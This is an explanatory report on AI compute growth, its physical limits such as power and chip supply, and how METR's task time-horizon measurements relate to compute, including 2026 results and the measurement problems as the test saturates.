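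In December 2025 Ho, Edelman and two colleagues argued that electric power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, and the record since then mostly supports them. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a rate of 2.3 times a year. Chips get about 40% more efficient each year, so the computing power of the largest site grows about 3.2 times a year. That is close to the 3.6 times a year that training compute would grow if runs stopped getting longer. Developers could also link distant sites, and Epoch has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen of them.

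But power is delaying many projects. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centres planned for 2026 have been delayed or cancelled, and that the wait for transformers has grown from 24 to 30 months to four to five years. These limits are soft, but a five-year wait affects a forecast for 2029 as much as a hard bound would.

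| Limit | Type | When it would bind at recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a training run | Soft: cost of starting early | 2026 to 2028 |
| Two companies' share of world AI compute | Definition: 100% | 2029 to 2031 |
| AI investment as a share of world output | Definition: 100%, with a much lower practical limit | A few years after the companies' share stops rising |
| Chip factories | Soft: 4 to 5 years to build | Late 2020s |
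| Power and grid connections | Soft: up to 5 years' wait | Already delays some sites |

### From compute to the length of tasks

Compute matters to most people because of what models can do with it. METR measures this by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024.

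*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns this into a conditional forecast of the time horizon for any assumed path of compute. The derivation has four steps.

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises Y by γ%, then g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)].
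2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E. The yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where β measures how much harder ideas become to find.
3. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. It settles at a constant value only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).
4. If training and experiments both grow at the same rate as total research compute R, then g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R).

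As long as γ is constant, growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth halves growth in the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over that period. With their estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, each log point of compute growth adds about 0.89 log points to the time horizon.

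To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms, so compute is the main difference between them. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the time horizon within each family and test, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The Llama models all trained on the same data whatever their size, so some probably used their compute less efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The evidence is thin, because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons were estimated from other tests. The trend also flattens slightly at the highest levels of compute.

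The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. Allowing for the flattening makes the delays much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

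If training runs stopped getting longer, the effect would be much smaller than that of a slowdown in all compute, because run length affects only C. In the model, the time horizon doubles every 5.8 months if C and E both grow fivefold each year. If run lengths then stop growing and experiments continue as before, the doubling time rises only to 6.5 months.

### What 2026 has shown

Compute growth has not slowed, so nobody can yet test the predicted delays, but the proportional relationship can be tested and has held up poorly. METR published its latest results for public models in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every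 3.6 months. The seven-month trend would have reached a working week in about 2028, and the forecast with slower compute in about 2030.

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10-fold a year. For the formula to predict that, compute would have had to grow more than 13-fold a year, several times faster than it did. The relationship between compute and the time horizon must have changed, and the change began in about 2024, before Whitfill and colleagues published.

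*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis of the faster trend, attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies initially used little compute for this training and increased it quickly, but it cannot exceed their total training compute. The analysis therefore predicted that the time horizon would return to its slower trend in 2026 or 2027. It had not done so by November 2026.

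AI systems are also helping with the research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments need compute and that researchers, human or AI, are not the constraint. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself without more compute, and they say their forecast holds only until one begins. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this question. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speedup also depends on unreleased models, since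 the time horizon of public models has kept almost the same doubling time all year.

To estimate how much AI help with research could change the forecast, an appendix by Whitfill and colleagues models algorithmic progress as depending on both compute and research staff, with a weight of two thirds on staff. If compute grows fivefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, the time horizon grows 3.0-fold a year. If AI made the effective research staff grow tenfold a year, the time horizon would grow 5.1-fold. Matching the observed tenfold growth in the time horizon would require effective staff to grow about a hundredfold a year, so AI help alone probably does not explain the faster trend.

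The same calculation assumes that labour and compute substitute for each other moderately well. If they are complements, the gains from AI researchers will fade as experiments run short of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed through extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is already the bottleneck, but does not rule out compute becoming the bottleneck later.

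The table shows the time horizon's doubling time if all research compute grew at various rates. The middle column uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates. The last column rescales the relationship so that fivefold annual compute growth gives the doubling time METR now observes.

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time, 2019–2025 relationship | Doubling time, recent relationship |
|---|---|---|
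| 5 times | 5.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 2.5 times | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.4 times | 28 months | 17 months |

A slowdown in compute still matters in both columns, but it would now start from a much longer time horizon. Going from a working week to a working month takes about 2.1 doublings. Even if compute growth had fallen to 1.4 times a year in November 2026, the time horizon would reach a month in late 2029 under the recent relationship and in 2031 under the older one, both earlier than the forecast of 2033.

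### When the test fills up

The time horizon also has a bound. METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it many tasks, fitting a curve that relates its success rate to how long each task takes people, and finding the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model cannot pass more than 100% of the tasks, and when it passes nearly all of them, too few failures remain to locate that length.

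METR's test reached this stage in early 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. In February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already looked much too low. The score's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.

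METR has since added longer tasks, but task length may become a less useful measure of ability as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that people can divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces and hand them out, which they can hardly do with an hour's debugging. A model that reliably completes two-week tasks might therefore manage much longer projects, and its measured time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

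Short tasks have a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in the time horizon required little improvement in AI systems. METR also had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

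The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not correct for a possible bias, since METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

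AI's performance on software tasks with checkable answers may also be a poor guide to its performance on other work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The company figures come from real and often messy work, so they measure something different, but they matter more for forecasting AI's effect on research.

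A break will be hard to see because time horizons are measured imprecisely. If run lengths stopped growing in 2027, the doubling time given by the formula would rise from 3.6 months to about 4.0. After a year, the time horizon would be about a fifth lower than on the old trend, a gap far too small to detect with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. A slowdown in compute would show up in chip sales and company spending much sooner than in any test of the models.
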